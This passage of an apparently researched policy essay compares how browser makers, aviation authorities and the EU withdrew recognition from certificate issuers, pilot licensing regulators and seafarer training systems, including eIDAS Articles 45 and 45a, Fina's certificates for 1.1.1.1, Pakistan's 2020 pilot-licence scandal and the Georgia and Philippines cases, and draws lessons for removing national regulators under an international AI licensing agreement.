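1. Any accepted CA can certify any website, so one bad CA endangers everyone who uses the browser.
2. An attacker can use a false certificate immediately, and nobody can undo the interception afterwards.
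3. The browser maker can protect its users within hours.
4. A supervisor may be slow, mistaken or under pressure from its own government.
5. The browser maker must therefore be able to reject an issuer at once, and nobody should be able to make it take back an issuer it considers dangerous.

Earlier cases support some of each side's arguments. Google had a conflict of interest over Symantec, and DigiNotar could not appeal to an outside body, which bears out the CAs' complaints. But the Dutch government's mistaken assurance about DigiNotar gives browser makers reason to doubt official judgements.

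The two sets of premises are mostly compatible, since browser makers could act first and a public authority could then hear appeals. The remaining disagreement is over whose decision stands if the browser maker and the supervisor still disagree after an investigation.

Each provider gets its approval from one member state, which weakens the argument about elected governments. A user in Portugal would depend on the judgement of a supervisor in Cyprus, whose government she cannot vote out. European Signature Dialog answered that one browser maker's error already affects people in every member state. That is true, but under the proposed rule browsers would accept CAs approved by any of 27 governments as well as those their makers had chosen, so more CAs could put users at risk.

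### What Articles 45 and 45a require

The revised law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, dates from 11 April 2024. Article 45 of the resulting text, the European Union's *eIDAS Regulation* (2024), requires browser makers to recognise QWACs that meet the law's requirements, display the identity data in a user-friendly way, and make their browsers work with QWACs. Small companies are exempt from the last of these duties for their first five years as browser makers. Article 45 also rules out any mandatory requirements for QWACs beyond those in the law and its standards.

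Article 45a forbids browser makers to take measures that conflict with these duties, with one exception:

1. A browser maker may take precautionary measures if it has "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or the loss of integrity of an identified certificate or set of certificates. It does not need permission, but the measures may cover only those certificates.
2. It must send its concerns and a description of the measures, in writing and without undue delay, to the Commission, the supervisory body, the holder of the certificate and the provider that issued it.
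3. The supervisory body must acknowledge the notice and investigate.
4. If the certificate keeps its qualified status after the investigation, the supervisory body must ask the browser maker to end the measures.

The national supervisory body therefore makes the final decision under the procedure, although Article 45a says "request" rather than "order". The article sets no deadline for the investigation and no penalty for ignoring the request. A browser maker that ignored the request would probably still be breaking the law, because the duty to recognise the certificate would apply again.

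The exception would cover a break-in like DigiNotar's, but a browser maker would have had to argue that everything the company had issued was one identified set, because nobody could list all the false certificates. The exception fits Entrust's case even less, because there was no break-in. If a provider of QWACs kept breaking rules and promises as Entrust did, a browser maker might have to complain to the supervisor and keep accepting the provider's certificates in the meantime.

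The supervisory body that investigates also approved the provider, so it may have to admit its own mistake. Browser makers can block a certificate before the investigation begins, so the Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) went too far in arguing that no procedure after the fact could remove the risk. But an independent reviewer would have met the certificate authorities' demand for an appeal without leaving the decision to the body that approved the provider.

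Supporters of the draft had also cited a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. It stated that the duty to recognise QWACs would not affect browser makers' freedom to secure web traffic as they thought best. The scientists replied that the recital contradicted the articles, and doubted that a court would give it priority.

### How the technical standard reduced the conflict

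The European Commission had until 21 May 2025 to choose technical standards for QWACs. It adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) on 16 December, about seven months late. The regulation applies from 6 January 2027, to give providers time for audits. For browsers, it prescribes a February 2025 ETSI standard that allows two arrangements.

A website can use a QWAC as its only certificate. Feisty Duck's *QWAC technical details emerge* explains that the certificate must then meet the root programmes' requirements like any other. Dikshit and colleagues point out that, in that case, the issuer must be on both the browser's list and a national trusted list.

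Alternatively, the website can use two certificates:

1. The browser sets up the encrypted connection with an ordinary certificate from a CA that its maker accepts.
2. The website's reply includes the address of a small file, called a binding.
3. The browser fetches the file. It identifies the ordinary certificates that belong with the QWAC, and carries a signature made with the QWAC's private key.
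4. If the signature is valid and the file covers the certificate in use, the browser can show the name from the QWAC.

With two certificates, the browser maker decides which CAs may secure the connection, and the EU decides which providers may vouch for the owner's name. If Mozilla rejected a Croatian provider for encryption, a site could buy its ordinary certificate elsewhere and still use the provider's QWAC. A false QWAC would not let anyone intercept traffic, but a fraudster could obtain one in a bank's name and use it on his own site, so browser makers would still need to be able to block false QWACs quickly.

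This arrangement meets most of the critics' security objections, and the Commission wrote in the preamble to its regulation that browser makers remain free to secure connections as they see fit. But the regulation did not change Articles 45 and 45a, so a provider could still argue in court that a browser must accept its QWAC without a second certificate. Dikshit and colleagues concluded that many of the arguments on both sides depended on how the EU and browser makers would implement the law.

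They also knew of no official guidance on how browsers should display the names, and noted that some QWACs involve much weaker identity checks than others. A copy of Firefox's source code on Searchfox from April 2026 contains functions for checking QWACs and bindings, but this does not show that users see the names.

### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1

Croatia's Financial Agency, Fina, runs a CA. Microsoft accepted the CA's root, but Google, Mozilla and Apple did not. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the American company that uses the address for a public DNS resolver. Software that sends encrypted queries to the resolver checks the certificate for this address.

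Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists what an attacker would have needed: the private key of one of the certificates, users whose software accepted Fina's root, and a way to intercept those users' traffic. The attacker could then have read their queries and sent them false addresses. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone did this, but it cannot normally detect interception between users and its servers.

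Outsiders found the certificates in the public logs. Someone posted about them on the Hacker News website on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina had issued the first one. Cloudflare misjudged two private reports before it reacted to a public one on 3 September. The same day, Zhang (2025) told a Mozilla mailing list in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid. The service Cloudflare runs to monitor the logs for its customers did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses.

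The discovery supports the browser makers' demand for the power to require certificate logging. Most DNS software does not require it, so Cloudflare considered itself lucky that Fina had logged the certificates. Cloudflare advised every root programme that included Fina to make logging compulsory.

Fina said its staff had made the certificates for internal testing and had entered the address by mistake. In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic reported on Fina's behalf that the private keys had never left its controlled environment and that staff had destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this. Perincic counted 13 certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle. He blamed incomplete procedures, poor training and internal checks that focused on customers' certificates.

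A typing error does not explain twelve certificates issued over 18 months. Fina's written rules had allowed test certificates from its live system since 2019, and many of these named domains that nobody had registered. Other participants on Zhang's mailing-list thread soon found more faulty certificates, some for private network addresses and others for names containing spaces. When asked on 19 September why his report had left these out, Perincic replied that Fina had first examined the cases it considered most dangerous.

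Participants also objected to the reason Fina gave when it revoked the certificates. Fina used a code for cases where the holder no longer has the right to a name or address, although it had never checked that the holder had that right. One participant pointed out that some codes mean a certificate should no longer be relied on, while others mean it was never safe.

### What Microsoft and the supervisor did

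Cloudflare alerted Fina, Microsoft and the Croatian supervisory body on 3 September. About nine hours later, Microsoft told Cloudflare it was blocking the certificates. Fina had revoked nine of the twelve before the case became public, and revoked the other three the next morning.

Fina itself informed the supervisory body on 4 September. The supervisory body asked for more information on 10 September, and on 16 September it approved Fina's proposed measures and requested a new conformity assessment as soon as possible. Fina's full incident report ends before any result of that assessment. The supervisory body was much slower than Microsoft, but it had to find out whether Fina was still fit to issue certificates, while Microsoft needed only to block a few of them.

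Fina described the certificates as organisation-validated, an ordinary commercial type, and the supervisor's involvement does not make them QWACs. A provider's entry on a national trusted list covers only the services it names, and neither Fina's full report nor Cloudflare's account identifies the Fina services on Croatia's list. Neither document suggests that Article 45 obliged a browser to accept these certificates.

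If the certificates had been QWACs, Article 45a would have let Microsoft act just as quickly, because it could identify them and had good evidence that they were improper. Microsoft would have had to notify the holder, listed on the certificates as TEST D.D., a fictional company, but not Cloudflare, the company that an attacker could have impersonated.

Article 45a would have been less useful against Fina as a whole. By mid-September, browser makers might reasonably have wanted to reject all of Fina's certificates until the assessment was finished. But Fina denied any security breach, and a browser maker might have struggled to show that all of Fina's certificates formed one unsafe set.

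Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not accept the certificates by default at any point during the 18 months, because their makers had not included Fina's root. A right to block certificates only after a problem was discovered could not have given their users that protection. But the case does not prove that these companies judged Fina better than Microsoft did. Zhang's thread records Mozilla's statement that Fina had never been part of its programme, but not whether Mozilla had ever examined and rejected Fina. Microsoft, which is also an American company with a root programme, had not caught the problem either.

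### The last word on an AI regulator

The same dispute would arise under an AI agreement if country A refused licences from country B's regulator and B demanded that A accept them again. The argument that elected governments should decide could not settle it, because both sides would be governments, with A's answerable for the data centres on its territory and B's for its regulator.

A should also be able to refuse B's licences before a hearing when B has failed repeatedly but there is no known breach, a case Article 45a does not clearly cover. But if A could refuse them indefinitely, it could use safety as an excuse to shut out B's developers. A third party should therefore decide, by a fixed date, when the refusal ends. The deadline matters more here than for websites, because a website owner can usually buy a certificate elsewhere the same day, while an AI developer may not find another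 large data centre for months.

The arrangement with two certificates could also make such disputes smaller. An operator in A could accept B's signature as proof of who the developer is, while A's own regulator decided whether the training run was safe enough to start. If B's safety inspections then proved unreliable, A could stop relying on them without having to question the identity of every developer B had registered. However, developers would face two safety reviews, which mutual recognition is meant to avoid.

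## Pilots' and seafarers' licences that other countries stopped accepting

A pilot's licence resembles an AI licence more closely than a website certificate does, because a national regulator issues it and other countries have promised by treaty to accept it. In June 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister announced that 262 of the country's 860 active pilots had suspicious licences. European and British authorities then barred Pakistan International Airlines for more than four years, although Pakistan cleared most of the 262 within six months. Ships' officers work under a similar system. The European Union stopped recognising officers' certificates from Georgia in 2010, but it kept recognising those from the Philippines although inspections repeatedly found problems there.

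### The rule and its condition

The Chicago Convention is the founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency and one of the models for the proposed IAIO. *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, South Africa's paper for ICAO's assembly, quotes Article 33 of the convention. Under that article, countries must recognise a pilot's licence that the aircraft's country of registration has issued or, if the licence came from elsewhere, "rendered valid", but only if the requirements behind the licence at least match ICAO's minimum standards.

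When a Pakistani pilot flies a Pakistani aircraft to Paris, France relies on Pakistan's regulator. If she flies a Vietnamese aircraft for Vietnam Airlines, Vietnam has to decide whether to validate her Pakistani licence, and France relies on Vietnam. An AI agreement could do the same when the developer is in country B and the chips are in country A. A's regulator would validate the licence B issued and answer to the other members for that decision.

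The condition in Article 33 concerns a country's licensing requirements, and Pakistan's looked adequate on paper because candidates had to pass eight exams. Read literally, the article might oblige other countries to accept a licence even if an official let the pilot skip the exams. Other governments can argue that Pakistan did not issue such a licence under its requirements at all. But they cannot tell from the licence whether the pilot took the exams, so they have to judge how well the regulator works.

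### Three checks on aviation regulators

ICAO audits its members' regulators and calculates the percentage of safety oversight requirements that each country has effectively implemented. If it finds a serious fault, it can issue a "significant safety concern", and an ICAO committee later decides whether the country has resolved it. ICAO can advise a regulator to stop issuing licences, but other countries decide whether to keep a foreign airline out.

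The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments of aviation regulators in countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to do so, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. It puts a regulator that meets ICAO's standards in Category 1 and any other in Category 2. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists missing laws, unqualified staff and poor records among the faults that lead to Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may continue existing flights under closer surveillance, but they can add new ones only by hiring an aircraft and crew from an airline whose regulator is in good standing.

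In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA introduced a freeze that starts earlier. Once the FAA told a regulator that it had a safety concern and would reassess the country, it would hold flights at their current level until it reached a decision. It would also stop accepting that regulator's approvals under bilateral agreements. The FAA did this partly to free itself from outside pressure to delay. A similar freeze would give the IAIO the emergency step it needs while investigating a regulator.

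The FAA reported that two-thirds of the regulators in its first assessments had deficiencies, whereas 90% of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022. It cited this as broad evidence that the programme works. However, the FAA drops countries from the list if they have no flights to the United States and little contact with it. Removing an inactive Category 2 country raises the percentage without improving safety.

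The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) authorises individual foreign airlines. Separately, the European Commission keeps an air safety list, usually called the blacklist, of airlines that it bans or restricts. EASA suspended PIA's authorisation, but PIA was not on the blacklist, as FlightGlobal explained. Britain has its own air safety list.

The American and European measures apply to airlines, although the problem in Pakistan was pilots' licences. A government that doubts a foreign regulator can keep out airlines from that regulator's country much more easily than it can re-examine hundreds of pilots. Pilots who obtained their licences honestly then lose their routes too.

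### The minister and the authority

Officials in Pakistan had known about irregular exams since 2018. In January 2019 a senior official of the Civil Aviation Authority, which issues pilots' licences, asked for an inquiry. According to Dawn's summary of a government report to the Islamabad High Court, the investigators concluded from computer records that 262 pilots had obtained licences through what they called "fake" exams. The authority later asked 34 Pakistan International Airlines pilots to explain how they had been on flying duty and in an exam on the same date.

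The matter became international news after a PIA aircraft crashed in Karachi on 22 May 2020, killing 97 people. On 24 June the aviation minister, Ghulam Sarwar Khan, presented parliament with the preliminary report on the crash and the results of the licensing inquiry. APP's *262 pilots have 'suspicious flying licences'; to be grounded immediately* quotes him saying that some exams were dated on days when nobody worked, and that some pilots had taken none of the eight papers. According to The Media Line's *40% of Pakistan's Active Commercial Pilots Have Bogus Licenses, Aviation Minister Says*, he also told parliament that other people had sat exams for some pilots and that 40% of licences were fake, although 262 out of 860 is about 30%. Three weeks later he told a Senate committee that he had said "dubious", not "fake".

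The authority grounded the 262 pilots on 26 June and published their names, partly to protect everyone else's reputation. The list was out of date. PIA said 36 of its 141 pilots on the list had retired or left, and another airline, Air Blue, said the same of seven of its pilots, according to The Express Tribune's *Pilots challenge govt’s ‘flawed’ list on licences*.

On 13 July the authority's head wrote to his counterpart in Oman that all its licences for commercial and airline pilots were "genuine and validly issued" and that none were fake. Dawn's *All licences issued to pilots are genuine* (2020) says his letter directly contradicted the minister. The two men were partly talking about different things, since the licences were authentic in that the authority had issued them, but some were not legitimate because their holders had not passed the exams. The head of the authority was wrong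 to add "validly". He acknowledged discrepancies in the computer exams in the same letter, and Pakistan's cabinet had approved cancelling 28 licences six days earlier.

Foreign regulators and airlines that employed Pakistani pilots, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and Turkey, had asked the authority to confirm the pilots' licences. By the date of the letter, it had cleared 96 of the 104 pilots. Only the authority had the records, so other countries had to ask the organisation whose exams they doubted. They could have trusted its answers more if an outside examiner had kept a second set of results.

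### How many licences were bad

The government's report to the court in December 2020 accounts for all 262 pilots:

| Outcome | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Cleared | 172 |
| Licence cancelled after the inquiry | 50 |
| Licence suspended after failing verification | 32 |
| Licence cancelled before the inquiry | 2 |
| Died before the inquiry | 3 |
| Still under review | 3 |

The 84 pilots whose licences were cancelled or suspended were about a tenth of Pakistan's active pilots, far below the minister's figure of 40%. Dawn reported that the 32 with suspended licences already held a commercial licence and had cheated in the exam for a higher one. They therefore posed a different risk from someone who had never passed an exam.

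These figures are not a fully independent count either. In September, Dawn's *Licences issue closed on probe completion* gave the authority's own total of 180 cleared pilots, eight more than the government later reported to the court. A five-member committee set up by the government's aviation division had checked the pilots' credentials. Some of the exams were ten years old, so the committee may have cleared a few pilots for lack of surviving evidence, along with those who had plainly taken their exams.

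### Who bore the cost

EASA suspended PIA's authorisation on 30 June 2020, four days after Pakistan grounded the pilots. The US Department of Transportation revoked the airline's permission for charter flights in July. The FAA put Pakistan in Category 2 on 15 July, but noted that no airline then operated regular scheduled flights between Pakistan and the United States (FAA, 2020). The rating alone would not have stopped existing flights, so PIA's charters ended because of the department's decision.

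The 172 cleared pilots lost flying time and had their names published on a list of suspected cheats. They included most of the PIA pilots on the list, since the airline had cleared 110 of its 141 by December, according to World of Aviation. Pilots who worked abroad could lose their jobs even if they were not on the list. An opposition member told parliament that various airlines had removed about 200, but she was arguing for the minister's resignation at the time, and Dawn's *Opposition wants minister fired over pilot licences row* (2020) gives no source for her figure. The minister told senators the same day that ten countries had asked about 176 pilots and that Pakistan had verified 166 of them.

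Some pilots went to court. ARY News' *IHC restores suspended licence of pilot* reports that the Islamabad High Court annulled the suspension of one licence, and that its chief justice complained that the regulator had been non-functional for two years. The Sindh High Court noted that the regulator had not given a personal hearing to a pilot who had apologised for anomalies in his exams and asked for a penalty or a chance to sit them again. Grounding pilots before hearing them was reasonable, since passengers' lives were at stake. But the regulator had the inquiry's results before the minister's speech, and could have used the time in between to correct its list and hear the pilots it named.

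PIA estimated that it lost about 40 billion rupees ($144 million) in revenue a year. In July 2026 a parliamentary subcommittee said the controversy had caused about $600 million in damage and grounded about 150 pilots (Bilal 2026, *New Report Reveals Policy Decisions That Nearly Destroyed PIA*). These estimates come from the airline and from politicians looking for someone to blame, and the pandemic would have cut PIA's revenue in 2020 and 2021 anyway. The subcommittee also blamed PIA's decline on taxes, foreign competition and bad management.

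It attributed the losses to the minister's statement and called for an inquiry into the controversy. In its letter to Oman, the authority had claimed credit for raising the matter voluntarily. If politicians remember the case mainly as a lesson about a careless speech, the next minister who learns of exam fraud will have a reason to keep quiet. The minister did exaggerate, and he could have waited until the authority had checked the names. But other countries could hardly have ignored the fraud if they had discovered it themselves.

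### The slow return of Pakistan's airlines

ICAO issued a significant safety concern about Pakistan's licensing exams on 18 September 2020. It advised the country's aviation authority to stop issuing new licences and recommended a review of all existing ones. *Revamping of Regulatory Oversight System in Pakistan* (2022), a paper that Pakistan submitted to ICAO's assembly, lists the reforms that followed. The authority separated examining from licensing, trained more inspectors and introduced a new electronic exam with more physical and computer security. It also handed the exams for flight crew to the international arm of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. This last step probably reassured foreigners most, because Pakistani officials could no longer fake a result on their own.

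ICAO's auditors visited Pakistan from 29 November to 10 December 2021 and gave it a score of 72.3%. ICAO closed the safety concern in a letter of 4 January 2022. EASA had required such an audit before it would consider lifting its ban, but it still refused to lift the ban. Its director called ICAO's decision "an important step towards a potential lifting of the suspension", according to ch-aviation's *EU retains ban on Pakistani carriers despite ICAO audit*.

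| Authority | Measure | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Safety concern, September 2020 | Closed in January 2022 |
| EASA | PIA's authorisation suspended, June 2020 | Lifted in late 2024, with flights from January 2025 |
| Britain | PIA banned, July 2020 | Lifted on 16 July 2025, with flights from October 2025 |
| US Department of Transportation | PIA's permission revoked, July 2020 | Direct flights still under discussion in August 2026 |
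| FAA | Category 2, July 2020 | No rating in the list of April 2025 |

Britain kept its ban for three and a half years after ICAO was satisfied, and for much of that time the international arm of Britain's own regulator was running Pakistan's exams. When the ban ended, TRT World's *Pakistani airlines to fly in British skies after five years* quoted the British committee as describing an "independent and technically driven process". PIA restored its routes gradually, returning to London in March 2026 and later to Birmingham.

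Pakistan argued at ICAO's assembly that all members should acknowledge an ICAO audit that raises no serious concern, though it accepted that they could ask for more information. The argument has some force, because several separate reviews of the same regulator are expensive and prevent a government from planning its reforms around one set of demands. But the concern ICAO had closed was about licensing exams, and EASA and Pakistan had also been discussing how the authority supervised airlines. Pakistan's score of 72.3% also meant that more than a quarter of what the auditors measured was not yet effectively in place. EASA had grounds to look further, but the long correspondence between regulators did little to help pilots who had been cleared in 2020 and wanted to fly to Paris.

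Pakistan, which the FAA had rated Category 2 (failing), is absent from the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), a list dated 18 April 2025. The FAA gave no reason in the list, but under its 2022 policy it would drop a country after two years without flights or the relevant kind of contact. It considered its information unreliable by then and thought an outdated Category 2 rating might be unfair to the country. Pakistan's removal did not give it a passing rating. An FAA team reviewed Pakistan's aviation authority in September 2025, and Arab News' *Aviation watchdog wraps up Pakistan safety review* reported that the verdict was pending. In August 2026, *Pakistan, US discuss direct "Air" connectivity* (Uddin, 2026) described talks between the authority and the American consul general, but no approval.

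Other countries have completed the FAA's process. The regulator of a Category 2 country gets a plan for correcting its faults, reports on its progress and can ask for a new assessment. Thailand's final assessment took place from 10 to 12 March 2025, and on the last day both sides signed a record that Thailand had resolved every finding. Mexico returned to Category 1 in September 2023 after more than two years in Category 2, according to Aviación al Día's *IATA welcomes Mexico's return to the FAA's Category 1 aviation safety rating* (2023). Mexico's case shows that the FAA will give a bad rating even to a neighbour with a great deal of air traffic to the United States, though this was easier because existing flights could continue.

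### How the EU recognises ships' officers

Ships' officers hold certificates of competency under the STCW convention, a 1978 treaty on training, certification and watchkeeping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, keeps a "white list" of countries it accepts as complying with the convention. The EU decides separately whether to recognise a country's certificates. A Georgian officer can serve on a Greek ship only if Greece endorses his certificate, and Greece may do so only if the European Commission recognises Georgia's system. The Commission can withdraw that recognition, a power that eIDAS does not give it over a member state's trusted list.

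Experts from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) inspect the schools and authorities for the Commission, and had been finding faults in the Philippines since 2006. When DW reported on the dispute shortly before the Commission's 2023 decision, exclusion from the IMO's white list was still only a possible consequence. The Philippines had evidently stayed on the list throughout those years, so a shipowner could not have learned from the list what the EU's inspectors were finding.

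### Georgia loses recognition and regains it

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) inspected Georgia in September 2006. The European Commission wrote to the Georgian authorities in February 2009 and March 2010, asking for evidence that they had dealt with the faults, and received four replies. In its *Commission Decision of 22 November 2010*, the Commission concluded that Georgia had dealt with only a very small part of them. Georgia still lacked some of the necessary rules, did not monitor its maritime schools properly, and fell short on many requirements for deck and engine officers. The Commission withdrew recognition of Georgian certificates more than four years after the inspection. According to *Commission ban on Georgian seafarers lifted*, published by the European shipowners' association ECSA, the problems also included forged certificates, though the Commission's decision does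 not list forgery among the unresolved faults.

Officers who already had an endorsement from an EU country could keep working until it expired, which could take up to five years. This resembles browser makers' cut-off dates for Entrust. The rule spared officers who had served safely for years, but it let some officers whose training the Commission had just found inadequate stay on European ships.

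In September 2012 Cyprus, which has a large merchant fleet, asked the Commission to recognise Georgia again. EMSA inspected the country the next month and found that Georgia still lacked some rules and training equipment and used simulators poorly. The Commission invited Georgia to submit a plan to correct these problems. In May and July 2013 Georgia reported that it had changed its rules, and it supplied evidence that it had bought the missing equipment.

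The Commission recognised Georgia again on 19 December 2013. One university in Batumi still needed a better electrical laboratory and lifeboat, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 19 December 2013* (2013) treats this as too small a fault to cast doubt on the whole system. Georgia had been unrecognised for 37 months, so an officer with a five-year endorsement from 2009 or 2010 would have kept the right to work on the endorsing country's ships throughout. The loss of recognition mainly harmed newly qualified officers and those whose endorsements ran out during that time.

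### The Philippines keeps recognition

EMSA first inspected the Philippines in 2006 and found maritime schools that did not comply with the convention. Senator Villanueva said in a statement published by the Senate of the Philippines that EMSA's assessments in 2010, 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2017 had found the same.

The Philippines came close to losing EU recognition of its seafarers' licences in 2014. To keep it, the government passed a law in March that put one agency, the Maritime Industry Authority (MARINA), in charge of everything the STCW convention requires. The foreign secretary also ordered every Philippine ambassador in the EU to start a "sustained and broad-based diplomatic offensive" for more time, according to the Department of Foreign Affairs' *DFA obtains European reprieve for Filipino seafarers*.

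In December 2021 the European Commission warned that it would withdraw recognition of Philippine seafarers' certificates unless the Philippines took serious measures. On 31 March 2023 it announced that it would continue to recognise them because of the country's efforts, particularly in monitoring and supervising training, and offered technical assistance. The Philippine government acknowledged that the extension came with conditions, and The Maritime Executive's *EU Drops Proposed Ban of Filipino Seafarers Over Training Deficiencies* (2023) reported continuing concerns about the quality of private schools.

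### Dependence or reform

The Philippines is the world's leading supplier of seafarers. Almost 50,000 of its officers worked on European-flagged ships in 2023, according to MARINA's statement in Journal News' *Europe to recognize Pinoy seafarers’ certificates*. European shipowners had good reason to keep them, and shipping organisations supported the Philippine government. Georgia had no comparable influence over European shipping.

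This dependence seems a good explanation for why the Commission gave the Philippines so long. By the end of 2010, both countries had known about their faults for roughly four years, but only Georgia had lost its recognition. If Villanueva was right that inspectors kept finding the same problems until 2017, reforms cannot explain why the Commission kept waiting in those years. The Philippine faults may have been less serious than Georgia's at first, which would weaken the comparison, but a small country would probably have lost its recognition after seven more years of similar findings.

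Dependence on Filipino officers explains the 2023 decision less well. The Commission had seriously threatened to withdraw recognition, and it spent more than a year examining a reply that its press officer called "very extensive". Georgia lost recognition in 2010 because its replies covered so little. The Commission restored recognition after Georgia had corrected most of its faults, although one remained. The Commission had also recognised Israel in June 2010, five months before it dropped Georgia, despite shortcomings in Israel's schools and its rules on survival training. Small suppliers can therefore get recognition without a perfect system, so the Philippines did not need to supply 50,000 officers to have its last few faults excused.

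However, most of the evidence for reform comes from people who wanted the Philippines to stay recognised. The Commission had to defend its decision, MARINA was describing its own work, and the shipowners needed crews. Reform and dependence are also hard to separate as explanations, because a government with tens of thousands of jobs at risk has more reason to reform than one with a few hundred. The Philippines probably got years of extra time and a great deal of help because shipowners depended on its seafarers, and then reformed enough to pass.

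Withdrawal would have been less abrupt than the size of the workforce suggests, because existing certificates would have remained acceptable until they expired, within five years at most. If the expiry dates were evenly spread, European ships would have lost roughly 10,000 Filipino officers a year, a serious shortage that would have grown every year until the EU restored recognition. The FAA's freeze is easier to impose on a large partner because it holds traffic at its current level instead of reducing it. An AI agreement could cap B's licensed runs in the same way when B is too important to remove at once, though a cap would not affect runs already under way.

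## What the cases share, and a removal procedure for AI licences

Browser makers, national regulators and intergovernmental bodies have all stopped accepting some issuers. They differed most in how they treated documents people already held and in how an issuer could regain acceptance.

| Case | List keeper | Ground | Remedy | Existing documents | Hearing or appeal | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
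| DigiNotar, 2011 | Browser makers | A concealed break-in of unknown extent | Complete removal | Invalid within days, with brief exceptions for the Dutch government | None from browser makers; a Dutch court reviewed the regulator's separate decision | None; it went bankrupt |
| ANSSI (France) and CCA (India), 2013–14 | Browser makers | False certificates from a subordinate body | Scope limit | Valid only for listed domains | No outside appeal | The CCA later applied to Mozilla with a new system |
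| CNNIC, 2015 | Browser makers | Gave an unvetted firm the power to certify any site | Cut-off date | Valid if on a published list, in Chrome only for a limited time | No outside appeal | A new application |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | Browser makers | Poor supervision of its partners | Removal in stages | Invalid by October 2018 | Months of public discussion, no outside appeal | Rebuilding its systems; it sold the business instead |
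| Entrust, 2024 | Browser makers | Repeated faults and broken promises | Cut-off date | Valid until expiry | A written response, no outside appeal | It hoped to return, but sold the business |
| A provider on an EU trusted list | National authority | A serious failure that it did not correct | "Withdrawn" status | Earlier signatures keep their status, later ones do not qualify | Usually a deadline to correct the fault first | Presumably a new audit and approval |
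| FATF grey list | FATF | Serious weaknesses in a country's laws or their use | Public warning | Business continues, with more attention to risk | The country can answer the published reasons | A completed plan and a site visit |
| Pakistan's pilots, 2020 | ICAO and several foreign authorities | Fraud in licensing exams | Mainly bans on the national airline | Pakistan rechecked 262 licences | Some pilots went to Pakistani courts | An ICAO audit, then each authority's own review |
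| Georgia's ships' officers, 2010 | European Commission | Uncorrected faults in rules and training | Loss of recognition | Valid until expiry, for up to five years | Written replies before the decision | A new inspection; Georgia returned after 37 months |

### What recurs, and where the cases conflict

List keepers could spare existing documents when somebody could tell the good ones from the bad. Nobody could do this for DigiNotar, but Pakistan had exam records that helped clear most of the suspected pilots. An AI regulator's evaluation files could protect the developers it licensed in the same way, provided the regulator could not alter the files afterwards.

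Issuers often lost recognition more for showing they were unreliable than for the original fault. DigiNotar hid its break-in, Entrust broke its promises and CNNIC ignored its own published practices. Comodo reported a similar break-in at once and kept its recognition, though its size may also have helped. Large issuers, such as Symantec and the Philippines, generally got more time.

Few of these issuers could appeal to an outside body. A country cannot sell its regulator as Symantec and Entrust sold their certificate businesses, so an AI agreement needs a better way to reinstate removed issuers than browser makers have offered.

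The cases conflict over how long documents should stay valid after their issuer is removed. When an EU provider loses its status, its customers can no longer make qualified signatures with their certificates, but a Georgian officer could keep working for years. The EU's rule is a small inconvenience to customers, because another provider can issue a new certificate, while the officer could not easily get his training certified elsewhere. An AI developer would have much the same difficulty as the officer. But an unsafe training run, like a false certificate, may do harm long before a document expires. A procedure for AI therefore has to separate good licences from bad ones quickly, so that leniency towards developers does not leave bad licences in force.

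The cases also differ on whether one assessment should bind everyone. Under the EU's rule it does, so a bad supervisor affects every member state. Pakistan, by contrast, satisfied ICAO's auditors and then waited more than three years for Britain to lift its ban on Pakistani airlines.

### Where the comparison is weakest

A website owner can buy a certificate from another CA within days, but a developer may have only one regulator with the power to license it. Members of an AI agreement could deal with this by naming a reserve issuer for every regulator in advance. The workload would be manageable, since Belfield expected frontier regulation to concern five to ten companies, each training a frontier model once or twice a year, or at most 20 licences a year worldwide. Secrecy is the harder problem, because B's government may forbid its developers to show their security arrangements to foreign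 officials. B would probably accept only an ally as its reserve issuer, and an ally may be too lenient.

Browser makers were also beyond the control of the CAs they rejected. Mozilla did not need DigiNotar's permission to distribute Firefox, but a cloud company in B may need permission from B's regulator to run its data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies help enforce AI rules, since they can already ration or cut off a customer's computing power. It also suggests that governments might license the cloud companies. A company that needs a licence from its regulator is unlikely to declare that regulator unfit.

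The best reply is that A's government can order an operator in A to refuse B's licences and protect it from lawsuits by customers it turns away. But this would not stop runs inside B, and a company with its head office in B and a data centre in A could receive contradictory orders. Heim and colleagues noted that cloud companies already face such conflicts over data they store abroad. An AI agreement should therefore give the country where the chips are located the final say over whether a run may use them.

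There may also be only a few issuers, and the countries with most of the computing power will be among them. If the other countries removed the American regulator from their list, American data centres could keep operating as before.

They could still use smaller remedies against a large issuer, such as a freeze on new licences or a second safety review for runs abroad. They could also set conditions on access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to do this together by requiring safety tests and independent audits. This could put pressure on American and Chinese developers without requiring control over their chips, but it would take effect mainly after training, which may be too late. There is no good remedy for an improperly licensed run inside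 a powerful country that refuses to stop it.

A regulator may even be licensing its own government's project. Belfield proposed that the United States, its allies and private companies carry out frontier training runs together. An American regulator would then be judging a project on which its own government's strategy depended. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on hiding violations. If a government were that determined, its regulator's approval would be weak evidence of compliance.

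For declared projects, members could require a second signature on the licence from an issuer whose government has no stake in the project and whose own staff have inspected it. Pakistan did something similar when it handed its pilots' exams to a British body. A secret project has no licence, so neither a second signature nor removing the regulator would help. Other countries would have to find the project by monitoring chips or using their intelligence services.

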